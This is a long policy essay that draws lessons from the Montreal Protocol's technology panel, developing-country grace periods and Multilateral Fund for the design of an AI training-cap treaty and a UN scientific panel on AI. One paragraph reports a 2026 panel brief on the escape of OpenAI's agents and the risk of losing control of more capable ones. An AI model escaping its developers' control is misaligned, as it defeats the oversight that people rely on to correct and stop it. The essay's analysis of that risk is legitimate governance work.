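In the first round, in 1989, scientists concluded that the 1987 limits were too weak to get rid of the Antarctic ozone hole. TEAP's predecessor concluded that it was technically feasible to cut the five original CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The next year, in London, the parties agreed to phase them out completely by then. With only the scientists' report, governments would have known that the 50% cut required in 1987 was too small, but they would have had to guess how much more their manufacturers could manage.

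### How the technology panel works

TEAP's current rules are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012. The panel has 18 to 22 members, about half from Article 5 countries if possible. Many of them chair one of the panel's technical committees. Each committee has about 20 members and specialises in one area: foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical uses and chemicals, or refrigeration and air conditioning.

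Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/17*, for example, the parties reappointed an American co-chair. Committee chairs choose their committees' members after consulting each expert's government. TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it has and needs. The parties have repeatedly urged one another to consult this table, as in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/8*. These reminders suggest that some governments had been nominating people without regard to TEAP's needs.

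Members of the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. Employees of chemical companies can join, but people who currently represent a party can't. The panel analyses technology and costs, and may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans. Its members work by consensus, include minority views in their reports and don't allow observers at their meetings. TEAP can comment on a committee's report but can't rewrite it before sending it to the parties.

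Under the conflict-of-interest rules, members declare their jobs, consultancies, patents and shares every year, as well as who pays for their work on the panel. Strong opinions and past jobs don't count as conflicts. If a member has a conflict, colleagues can exclude them from the topic or let them discuss it without taking part in the decision. Excluding a TEAP member who objects requires the support of three-quarters of the other members, so on a panel of 20, five colleagues could prevent it.

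TEAP mostly answers questions between the four-yearly reports. In July 2025, delegates discussed whether aircraft could do without halon 1301, which puts out fires in cargo holds. The fire suppression committee said that no alternative had been certified and that one was at least three or four years away even if testing resumed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2025). TEAP also reported that the propellants in today's asthma inhalers might be unavailable after 2030, and that at least nine large companies were developing inhalers with replacements.

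TEAP can set up a task force, normally for no more than a year, to handle a question that doesn't fit one committee. In 2023 one task force estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need about $1 billion for the next three years. Delegates asked for more analysis, and that October the parties agreed on just under $1 billion.

### Industry experts and their critics

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits industry experts with much of the technology panels' success. They served partly because they learned things useful to their own companies. Many of these companies used CFCs but didn't make them. An electronics manufacturer that cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 had little reason to defend the chemical once something else worked as well. An engineer who called a substitute impossible could also expect someone from a competitor to disagree.

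The 1989 panel was too cautious. It had thought developed countries could cut CFC consumption by 95% by 2000, but they had ended it by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. Industry experts may have underestimated what their industries could do, but the tighter limits also sped up the search for substitutes, an effect nobody could have measured in 1989. An AI panel would probably make the same kind of mistake.

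Methyl bromide is the strongest example for critics of relying on industry experts. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), Brian Gareau argues that the parties protected the profits of growers, especially California's strawberry industry, at the expense of the ozone layer. Many of these growers wanted to keep using the chemical, whereas electronics companies were willing to replace their CFC solvents. So industry experts are probably most useful when some of their employers would gain from a change, or at least lose nothing.

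Parties also dispute the other panels' findings when money is at stake. At the 2025 meeting, the EU, Norway and Switzerland questioned the environmental panel's conclusion that trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting chemical formed when some refrigerants break down, posed a minimal risk. The United States and two other countries warned against politicising the science.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

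The UN's panel on AI most resembles the ozone scientists' panel, though it also covers effects on society. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may come from the same country or employer. They summarise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can publish shorter briefs when they choose. They must disclose conflicts of interest and may not deal with military AI.

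The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The United States complained that the selection wasn't transparent and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes that Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on the panel.

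The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The panel also found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that there is little evidence on how well existing AI rules work.

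The panel then published two briefs. The first, in September, dealt with the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer (summarised in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping those agents didn't guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but it didn't predict a severe loss of control. In the second, published in November, it found that AI tools built for specific tasks in health and farming already have documented benefits, so countries don't have to develop frontier models to gain from AI (UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). This is the closest the panel has come to the kind of question TEAP answers, because it bears on what people could still do under a training cap.

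The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no treaty parties to advise, so nobody asks it whether a particular limit is feasible. It would also struggle to answer such a question, because its job is to summarise existing research and few researchers have studied what people would lose under a compute cap. Its next annual report is for the UN's AI dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

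### The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's two chairs, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*). The report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, so it too resembles the work of the ozone scientists.

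The safety report covers less ground than the UN panel's report but goes into more technical detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a similar division, with a broad UN process that could take several years and a faster annual assessment of advanced AI led by independent scientists. The safety report's review of safeguards overlaps with what a technology panel would do. But the report doesn't work out what a given limit would cost, and there are no parties that can submit questions for it to cover.

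The national AI safety and security institutes have more in common with TEAP's technical committees, because their staff test models themselves. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, and members have run joint tests. The British and American institutes can test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. But institute staff answer to their own governments, and they mostly study what models can do and how well safeguards work. They don't estimate what a hospital or a small company would lose if nobody could train a larger model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the network among several forums it considers "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

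### What an AI technology panel would be asked

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, and a health ministry asks whether developers could still train medical models. The panel might begin with some existing models. The figures below are public estimates.

| Model | Use | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
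| ESM3 | Designs new proteins | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Med-PaLM | Answers medical questions | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all for the general model underneath |

AlphaFold 2 would be well within the limit and wouldn't need inspectors' approval. ESM3 is slightly over, but its developers could probably have trained a slightly smaller version without much loss. The limit would prevent anyone from training Med-PaLM from scratch in the same way, but the draft would let a developer adapt an existing general model using up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. The panel could therefore tell the ministry that most current medical uses would survive, and that the main loss would be future assistants built on better general models.

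This answer would change as methods improved. If compute requirements fall tenfold each year, developers could train a new model as good as the one Med-PaLM is built on within a fixed cap after about five months. If the parties lowered the cap at the same rate, developers could never train such a model within it. The ministry would then want to know how many diagnoses doctors would miss with the narrower tools, which hospitals could answer better than AI companies.

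The parties would have other questions too, and most of the data is in private hands.

| Question | Data the panel would need |
|---|---|
| Could the training threshold fall to 10²³ FLOP next year? | Results of small training runs, and the compute behind products people rely on |
| How small could unmonitored chip clusters be without stopping university research? | Universities' chip inventories and records of computing jobs |
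| What would it cost to prepare a data centre for inspection? | Equipment prices, engineers' time and expected downtime |
| Can developers monitor AI agents reliably? | Incident logs, missed alarms and the cost of human review |

### Getting the data out of companies

A company that wanted a loose threshold could give the panel only the experiments in which small models did badly. Asking companies for more data wouldn't solve this, because they would still choose what to send. National regulators could instead require a full list of training runs, pick a sample and send the panel the results in a common format.

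Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a similar arrangement, in which national bodies collect and analyse data on AI risks and the UN combines their reports. This suits countries that want to keep control of their own data, but the reports can vary widely in quality and some may arrive late. These problems matter less for a technology panel, because most of the relevant companies are in the United States and China. But if either country refused to take part, the panel would know little about what the leading developers could manage.

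The panel could also draw on AI users, just as the early ozone committees included CFC users. Hospitals, banks and small AI developers could tell the panel when a smaller model was good enough for their work, and most of them have no stake in a large developer's next training run. Many do want more capable models and would lose out under a cap, so they aren't neutral. But a hospital can report its own error rates without revealing anyone's training methods.

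### Experts with a financial stake

Engineers at refrigerator companies could usually keep their jobs after the companies stopped using CFCs, but employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on whether the next large training run goes ahead.

Before governments set up the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a design for it in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Its core would be a committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of whom would currently work for a company or government or earn significant consulting income from one. Former employees could join. Companies would comment on drafts through an advisory council that met at least three times a year. The committee would also appoint working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, at most three of them from industry.

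The General Assembly required disclosure but didn't ban industry employees from the panel. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Morse and colleagues would allow a larger share than this 10% in a working group, but they wanted no industry employees in the core committee.

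Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its*, criticise the panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they want individual declarations, a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, and rules for excluding members from particular topics. They also note that the panel warned against relying on developers' own safety tests, then used a lot of evidence from developers and groups close to them. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't reflect hostility to having one.

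TEAP's rules would provide much of what Tucker and colleagues ask for, but two of them would work badly for AI. Members needn't declare shares they hold through general mutual funds, and AI and chip companies now make up a large part of many such funds. Members can also leave commercially confidential information out of their declarations if they stay out of all discussion of related topics. The experts at AI companies who know most about the latest training methods are often bound by the strictest confidentiality agreements, so this rule could exclude them from discussions of those methods.

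It would make sense for an AI panel to let company experts sit on technical committees, where it needs their knowledge, but keep them off the body that approves the final estimates. TEAP lets excluded members answer questions, and an AI panel should too.

Governments can bias a panel as well. Morse and colleagues would let a council of 40 states change the text of the UN panel's annual report by a two-thirds vote (27 states), hoping to make governments take the report seriously without giving each one a veto. TEAP's practice is better for feasibility estimates. The parties can ignore an estimate they dislike, but they can't rewrite it, so everyone can see when they have set a limit against the experts' advice.

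### Estimates that go out of date

A four-year reporting cycle would be far too slow for AI. If compute requirements fall tenfold each year, an estimate of the smallest training run that produces a useful model would be 10,000 times too high by the next report. Morse and colleagues suggested that each working group report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. TEAP's task forces are a good model for the extra reports, but an AI task force would need to finish in weeks.

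Producing advice quickly has drawbacks. The UN panel held more than 60 online meetings in the three months before its first report, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that its short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Recruitment is another problem. More than 150 experts work for TEAP and its committees without pay, and several governments said in 2025 that finding them was getting harder. An AI treaty should pay its experts, because few people who could earn a very high salary at an AI company will spend half the year answering governments' questions for free. The panel could also put an expiry date on each estimate, so that nobody relies on it two years later.

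### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

TEAP's reports are public, which causes few problems because a better way to clean circuit boards helps everyone comply. But if an AI committee discovered that a new training method cut compute requirements tenfold, the parties would need to know so they could lower their compute threshold, while publishing the method would help people train dangerous models on hardware that inspectors don't monitor.

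The committee could publish the factor of ten and show the method only to a few cleared experts, including some nominated by the United States and some by China. If experts from both countries confirmed the number, other governments would have a reason to trust it. A confidential report to all the parties wouldn't work as well, because someone in one of the nearly 200 governments would probably leak it.

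Secrecy of this kind conflicts with the demands of critics of the UN panel such as Tucker and colleagues, who want it to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and the evidence it receives. An AI technology panel could publish the same material for cost estimates and most questions about medical or university use, and withhold only the details that would help someone get around a limit. Its members would be tempted to withhold too much, especially if their employers also wanted secrecy, so people with no ties to the companies should decide what stays confidential.

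## Giving developing countries later or lighter obligations

In 1987 people in poorer countries used few CFCs, but many hoped to buy refrigerators soon. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave their governments ten extra years to meet its limits on CFCs, followed by binding deadlines of their own. An AI treaty could safely give some countries extra time to set up licensing and reporting. Extra time before the training cap applies would be much riskier, because a single training run may produce a dangerous model.

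### How Article 5 works

A developing country qualifies under UNEP's *Article 5* if it consumes less than 0.3 kg of the original CFCs and halons per person per year, weighted by ozone depletion potential. For comparison, the United States consumed about 1.3 kg of CFCs alone per person in 1986. A country could qualify when it joined or at any later time before 1999, so a government just above the limit had a reason to reduce its consumption.

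Qualifying countries could wait ten years to meet their "basic domestic needs", as long as they stayed under 0.3 kg per person in the meantime. After that they had to follow their own schedule, which UNEP's *Annex A* lists beside the one for developed countries.

| CFCs | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
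| Cuts | 75% by January 1994 | 50% by January 2005, 85% by January 2007 |
| Phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |

The phase-out dates for developed and developing countries are 14 years apart rather than ten because the Article 5 schedule was based on the one the parties agreed in London in 1990, which ended in 2000. Developed countries later moved their own date up to 1996, but the Article 5 date did not change.

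Newer groups of chemicals have their own dates. Article 5 countries froze HCFCs in 2013 and must phase them out by 2030, apart from a small allowance for uses such as servicing old equipment. For HFCs, most Article 5 countries froze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A slower group, which includes India and the UAE, has until 2028 to freeze consumption and until 2047 to cut it by 85%. Many countries in this group are very hot and depend heavily on air conditioning.

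### What the delay cost

CFC consumption in the developing countries covered by Article 5 grew during the delay, but not by much. UNEP compared countries' reports for 1986 and 1997, in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential.

| CFCs | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, Article 5 countries | 131,023 | 139,908 | +7% |
| Consumption, other parties | 918,173 | 23,748 | −97% |
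| Production, Article 5 countries | 56,068 | 110,080 | +96% |
| Production, other parties | 1,002,183 | 47,541 | −95% |

Consumption in developing countries grew by about 8,900 tonnes, or 1% of the cut made by the other parties. Even this figure may be too high, because Nigeria reported 4,866 tonnes for 1997 and nothing for 1986. Growth looked more alarming in early reports. UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) put it at 54% by 1991, though only 20 Article 5 (developing) countries had sent complete figures. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) gives a rise of 39% between 1986 and 1990, excluding China and India, and notes that this was only 2% of what industrialised countries had cut.

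CFC production in Article 5 countries nearly doubled, partly because their factories replaced imports and partly because they found customers abroad. Exports rose from about 4,400 tonnes to 36,100. By 1997 India made three and a half times as much as it consumed, which is hard to reconcile with producing for "basic domestic needs".

The ceiling of 0.3 kg per person did almost nothing to limit growth. Article 5 countries had 4.4 billion people in 1997, so together they could have consumed 1.3 million tonnes of CFCs and halons without breaking it, slightly more than the whole world consumed in 1986. Consumption probably stayed low because substitutes became available and the Multilateral Fund paid factories to switch. The baseline was also badly designed, since a country that used more CFCs in 1995–97 could use more afterwards.

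### China's place under Article 5

China qualified easily. In 1997 it consumed about 51,000 tonnes of CFCs and 36,000 tonnes of halons, or only 0.07 kg per person. Yet it was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, and its CFC production had more than quadrupled since 1986. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attribute its growing share to the phase-outs in industrialised countries and to its economic growth of about 12%.

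The history of the ozone treaties also gives some support to binding deadlines. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, then changed its methods and met the compulsory 1999 freeze. But China is only one country, and it also wanted to keep its payments from the fund.

The protocol has no income limit and no automatic way to move a country out of Article 5 as it gets richer. China had the world's second-largest economy in 2014 and was still on the list, as a US regulation reproduced by FindLaw shows. The UAE moved into Article 5 during the 1990s. UNEP counted it outside the group in 1993, but the 1997 figures include it, at about 0.25 kg per person.

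### Four kinds of lighter obligation for AI

An AI treaty could lighten a country's obligations in at least four ways. Each needs its own eligibility test, because a country's wealth doesn't reliably indicate how many chips it has.

- **Later dates for licensing and reporting.** A government may need time to pass a law and hire staff. A sensible test is total national capacity, for example under 10,000 H100-equivalents, because this is how much computing power the other parties would know less about during the delay.
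- **A compute allowance.** If the treaty freezes national stocks of chips, some countries could keep adding chips up to a ceiling. The closest copy of Article 5 would be a test per person, such as two H100-equivalents per 1,000 people.
- **Lower fees for licences and inspections.** Here the obvious test is income, and the World Bank's line for high-income countries is already in wide use.
- **No routine inspections.** This would suit countries with too few chips to train a dangerous model.

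The last test needs a calculation. An H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year, so the number of chips needed to finish a run within a year is

cap in FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10²²).

For the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, this comes to about 60 chips, which is fewer than many universities own. A high-end gaming card counts as about a third of an H100, so 200 gaming computers would put a country over the threshold if inspectors counted them. Almost no country would therefore qualify for the exemption. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the size of the largest runs at the start of 2026, the threshold would be about 6,000 chips, and most countries would probably qualify.

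### Testing China, India, Kenya and the UAE

Nobody publishes reliable national totals, so the capacities below are rough estimates from public reports of chip sales, government programmes and export approvals. India's national AI programme, for instance, offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds by the end of 2025. In November 2025 the United States let the Emirati company G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, which together have the computing power of around 100,000 H100s. Incomes are for 2024.

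| | China | India | Kenya | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 50,000 | Under 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Per 1,000 people | 1.1 | 0.03 | Under 0.02 | 9 |
| Income per person | $13,700 | $2,700 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Later dates? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compute allowance? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower fees? | Yes, just | Yes | Yes | No |
| No inspections, cap of 10²⁴? | No | No | Probably not | No |
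| No inspections, cap of 10²⁶? | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of these answers would stay the same even if the estimates were off by a factor of three, but China's could change. China would fail the per-person test if it had twice as many chips as the table assumes, and its income in 2024 was so close to the World Bank's threshold that it may have crossed it since.

The UAE has no case for later or lighter obligations on AI, although it is classed as a developing country under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty that simply reused the Article 5 list would give concessions to one of the richest countries in the world, which is also building some of the largest data centres.

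China passes the per-person test for the same reason as in 1997, its very large population. The test is also very loose for India, which could own about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at two per 1,000 people. That is nearly 60 times its present stock and enough for about 46,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. This would be tolerable only if the cap on individual runs applied to all those chips. The parties should also repeat every test each year, because one large data centre can change a country's position completely.

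### Why a delay shouldn't cover the training cap

The damage from CFCs depended on the total amount released worldwide over many years. Kenya consumed about 250 tonnes in 1997, out of 164,000 worldwide, so its delay hardly affected the ozone layer. Even the combined growth in consumption across all Article 5 countries was small compared with the cuts elsewhere.

One training run in one country can defeat a training cap. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the estimated total for the UAE, can perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. If the UAE had a grace period from the cap, a developer could train a prohibited model there and copy it to any other country. Shortening the grace period from ten years to one would not prevent this.

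The delay would also attract developers who wanted to avoid the cap. Their engineers could manage a training run from another continent, so they would need only chips, electricity and a building, which can go up in a few months. A small country with cheap power could earn a lot from such customers. Article 5 countries built a similar business exporting CFCs during their grace period, even though customs officers could look for the gas, and copies of a model would be harder to control because nobody can reliably stop them at a border.

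Parties could forbid their own companies to train above the cap anywhere in the world. This would stop an American company from avoiding the cap by renting chips in a country with a grace period. It would be less effective against a new company registered there, particularly if experienced engineers moved to join it.

Another part of Article 5 would be dangerous if drafters applied it to the training cap. An Article 5 country can notify the secretariat that it is unable to comply because it hasn't received enough money or technology. The parties then can't start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to discuss the problem. This delay is reasonable for a late report on refrigerants, but under a training cap it would let a government suspend enforcement against itself by notifying the secretariat, then finish a run that exceeds the cap, possibly long before the parties meet.

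### A delay for administrative duties

The usual reply is that the cap can bind every country from the first day while poorer countries get more time for the paperwork. The ozone experience suggests they would need it. By August 1993, only 20 of the 39 Article 5 countries that owed figures for 1991 had reported in full, compared with 26 of 35 other parties. UNEP found that countries' figures were poor when prepared without outside help and good once the countries had completed a national programme for phasing out the chemicals. It provisionally treated 40 developing countries with missing data as Article 5 countries. The parties later put a time limit on this status, which gave governments a reason to report.

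Late reports would probably do less harm in an AI treaty than they did in the early ozone years. Very few companies make advanced chips, so exporting countries could report every large shipment and its destination. Inspectors would then know roughly how many chips had arrived in Kenya, for example, even if the Kenyan government hadn't counted them yet. These figures would be a reasonable start, though resale and smuggling would make them less accurate.

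A clause might read:

> A party with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents may take up to two extra years to introduce licensing and to report on small chip clusters. This delay covers only computing for domestic users and ends when the party reaches 10,000 H100-equivalents. From the first day, every party must comply with the training cap, list its large data centres and give inspectors access to them.

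The restriction to domestic users comes from Article 5 and makes the delay much less attractive to foreign developers. Access for inspectors has to start immediately because 10,000 H100-equivalents are still enough for about 160 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. The parties could make the delay longer for some duties, but ten years would be far too long for an industry that replaces its chips about every five years.

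### The objection that an equal cap preserves inequality

A cap that applies to everyone at once still favours the countries that have already trained powerful models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies in those countries could generally keep running these models. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute used nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Falcon 180B in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model a year later. With a cap of 10²⁴, a Kenyan laboratory could never train a model that large. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because the treaty lets five countries keep weapons that all the others must give up.

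This objection is serious, but a grace period from the cap is a poor answer to it. Kenya has too few chips to compete at the frontier. A country with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than six years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the benefit would go to countries that are already ahead, such as China and the UAE, which could use the exemption immediately.

A compute allowance would help Kenya more, because its hospitals, universities and companies could acquire chips to run existing models and train small ones while richer countries' stocks stayed frozen. Developing countries could also have a real vote on when to raise the cap. Neither measure would give them a frontier model of their own, so they would probably want access to other countries' models too.

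### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI, a bigger role in decisions and the right to develop their own systems. They have had little reason to ask for later deadlines, because no treaty limits AI training yet.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that governance must also ensure access for the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. That April, African governments adopted a declaration in Kigali with plans for shared computing infrastructure and a $60 billion fund. In a July statement, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to develop AI and to regulate it within its own borders. At India's AI summit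 in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that promotes affordable access to AI on a voluntary basis.

China presents itself as a supporter of these demands. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for help for the Global South and for sorting AI risks into categories and tiers, though the tiers apply to AI systems, not countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the* (2025) develops similar ideas in more detail. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work for the Beijing-based conference, with contributors from countries such as Brazil and Sri Lanka. They regard differences in development as an obstacle to agreement, and inclusiveness as a precondition for joint governance. They also criticise export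 controls for reducing countries' ability and willingness to cooperate on safety.

An equal training cap would be hard to reconcile with a broad right to develop AI, unless governments read that right as covering only AI below the cap. The BRICS statement leaves this open. It is also unclear how many governments' views these texts represent. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. Kenya is one of the more active African countries, as a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and may care more about taking part in testing and decisions than about an exemption.

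China's status may be easier to settle than it was in the ozone talks. In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in current or future World Trade Organization negotiations, though it still calls itself one. If China made the same promise in AI talks, negotiators could use a per-person test without giving the world's second-largest AI power lighter rules.

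## Paying for participation and sharing benefits

Developing countries wanted money as well as time before they gave up CFCs. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying. The parties gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if both countries joined. The fund mostly pays for things that are easy to itemize, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. An AI fund could pay for regulators and chip registers in the same way, but most developing countries want access to AI itself, which would cost far more.

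### How the fund raises and spends money

Under Article 10, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, developed countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget among its members mainly by national income. A donor can count some bilateral aid towards its share if the aid relates strictly to compliance, provides additional resources and meets agreed incremental costs. The parties set a new budget, called a replenishment, every three years.

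An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven Article 5 countries approves the spending. It tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, which means at least four donors and four recipients when everyone votes. The UN Development Programme, UNEP, the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the World Bank carry out the projects.

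An incremental cost is what a country spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which the parties adopted in 1992, includes patents, new equipment and retraining. Higher running costs count only for a limited transition period. The cost of having to close a plant early also counts, unless the owner replaces it with capacity to make substitutes. Those evaluating an application should choose the most cost-effective option and consider whether the old plant has another use.

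The United States opposed the fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared an expensive precedent for climate change. Article 10 therefore says that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues. American negotiators would probably raise the same worry about AI.

### One factory's application

An imaginary refrigerator factory uses 40 ODP-tonnes of CFCs a year. The owner contacts the national ozone office, whose staff the fund helps to pay. UNIDO sends an engineer, who works out the following costs.

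| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $700,000 |
| Less a pump that the factory was about to replace anyway | −$150,000 |
| Retraining and testing | $50,000 |
| More expensive materials during the transition | $60,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$660,000** |
| Less 20% for a shareholder from a developed country | −$132,000 |
| **Grant** | **$528,000** |

The grant comes to $13.20 for each kilogram of CFCs that the factory stops using. For household refrigerators the Executive Committee set a ceiling of $13.76, so this application would just pass. The fund's secretariat checks the figures, the committee approves them, and the money goes to UNIDO, which pays suppliers as the work proceeds. Before UNIDO closes the project, it confirms that the owner has destroyed the old equipment and can't switch back to CFCs.

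The committee later moved from agreements for single factories to agreements with whole countries. A government promises a total that falls each year and receives its money in instalments, each dependent on an independent check of the previous total. Under its 1999 agreement, China was to receive $150 million for closing all its CFC production by 2010.

Conversions don't always go as planned. EIA (2025), the campaign group that traced the illegal CFC-11 to China, reviews six recent projects at refrigeration manufacturers. Five replaced an HFC with isobutane or propane and made their products at least 10% more energy-efficient. The sixth was at the Chinese company Hisense Kelon. It had to use more of a new foaming chemical to keep the foam strong and pay for extra mixing and storage equipment, though an auditor could find these costs on an invoice.

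### What the fund has spent

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that from 1991 to 2025 donors pledged $5.14 billion, the fund's committee approved $4.49 billion and the fund paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026 the committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. These projects have eliminated about 510,000 ODP-tonnes of consumption and production, at an average cost of roughly $8,800 a tonne.

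Countries that use small amounts of the chemicals received only about 9% of the money that the fund breaks down by type of country. That makes sense if the aim is to eliminate as many tonnes as possible, but even a country that uses little needs a licensing office and trained customs officers. In July 2026 Cuba argued that such fixed costs weigh more heavily on small consumers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. An AI fund would have the same problem with Kenya, which would need a regulator even though it has under 1,000 H100-equivalents. The AI fund could pay every eligible country a minimum sum and give more to those with many chips.

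Early replenishments averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). For 2024–2026 the parties agreed on a record $965 million. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that TEAP, the ozone parties' technology panel, estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The other $335 million was left over from earlier budgets.

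### The cost of not building frontier AI

For the refrigerator factory, an engineer can estimate what the owner would spend with the treaty and without it. Now suppose a laboratory wants to spend $1 billion on a training run that a treaty would ban. If the run has a 10% chance of producing a model worth $30 billion, the laboratory gives up an expected gain of

0.10 × $30 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion.

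If the chance is actually 3%, the same calculation gives a loss of $100 million, so the treaty leaves the laboratory better off. No auditor can determine which probability is right, and the laboratory has a strong incentive to claim the higher one.

The Multilateral Fund has paid factories for lost production, as in China, but those factories already existed and auditors could check their capacity and output. The nearest AI equivalent is a data centre that a training cap leaves idle. Its owner would have a weak claim, though, because the chips could run existing models for paying customers, and under the ozone rules such an alternative use reduces the cost of abandoning a plant.

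Compensating everyone for lost opportunities would also send the money to the wrong recipients. Most would go to the American and Chinese companies that have the most to lose from a cap, which are among the richest in the world. Kenya would receive almost nothing, because it could have built very little of what a cap would prohibit.

### Compliance, access and revenue

An AI fund could pay for compliance, for access to computing power and models, or for a share of AI companies' revenues. Only paying for compliance closely fits the definition in the ozone treaties.

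| Payment | Is it an incremental cost? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators, chip registers, inspections | Yes | Salaries, equipment, completed inspections |
| Moving chips into monitored buildings | Yes, less any savings | Transport, rent, downtime |
| Computing power for universities and hospitals | Only where the treaty makes their existing computing more expensive | The price before and after |
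| Access to frontier models | Mostly no | Use of the service |
| A share of AI revenues | No | Companies' accounts |

The third row is hard to classify. Suppose a university has 100 H100s in its basement and the treaty allows only 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the university has to rent space in a monitored data centre, the extra rent is an incremental cost. If it instead started with no chips and the fund gives it 100, that is a benefit of joining, and the treaty's rules don't provide a way to calculate the right amount.

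Compliance would be fairly cheap. Giving each of the 144 countries that the ozone fund has helped $1 million a year for a small regulatory office would cost $432 million over three years. Monitoring data centres would add to this. India has about 50,000 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $1.6 billion at about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. If monitoring equipment added 2% to the cost of the chips, India would need about $31 million. These are guesses, but they suggest that a fund the size of the ozone one could pay for most of the work.

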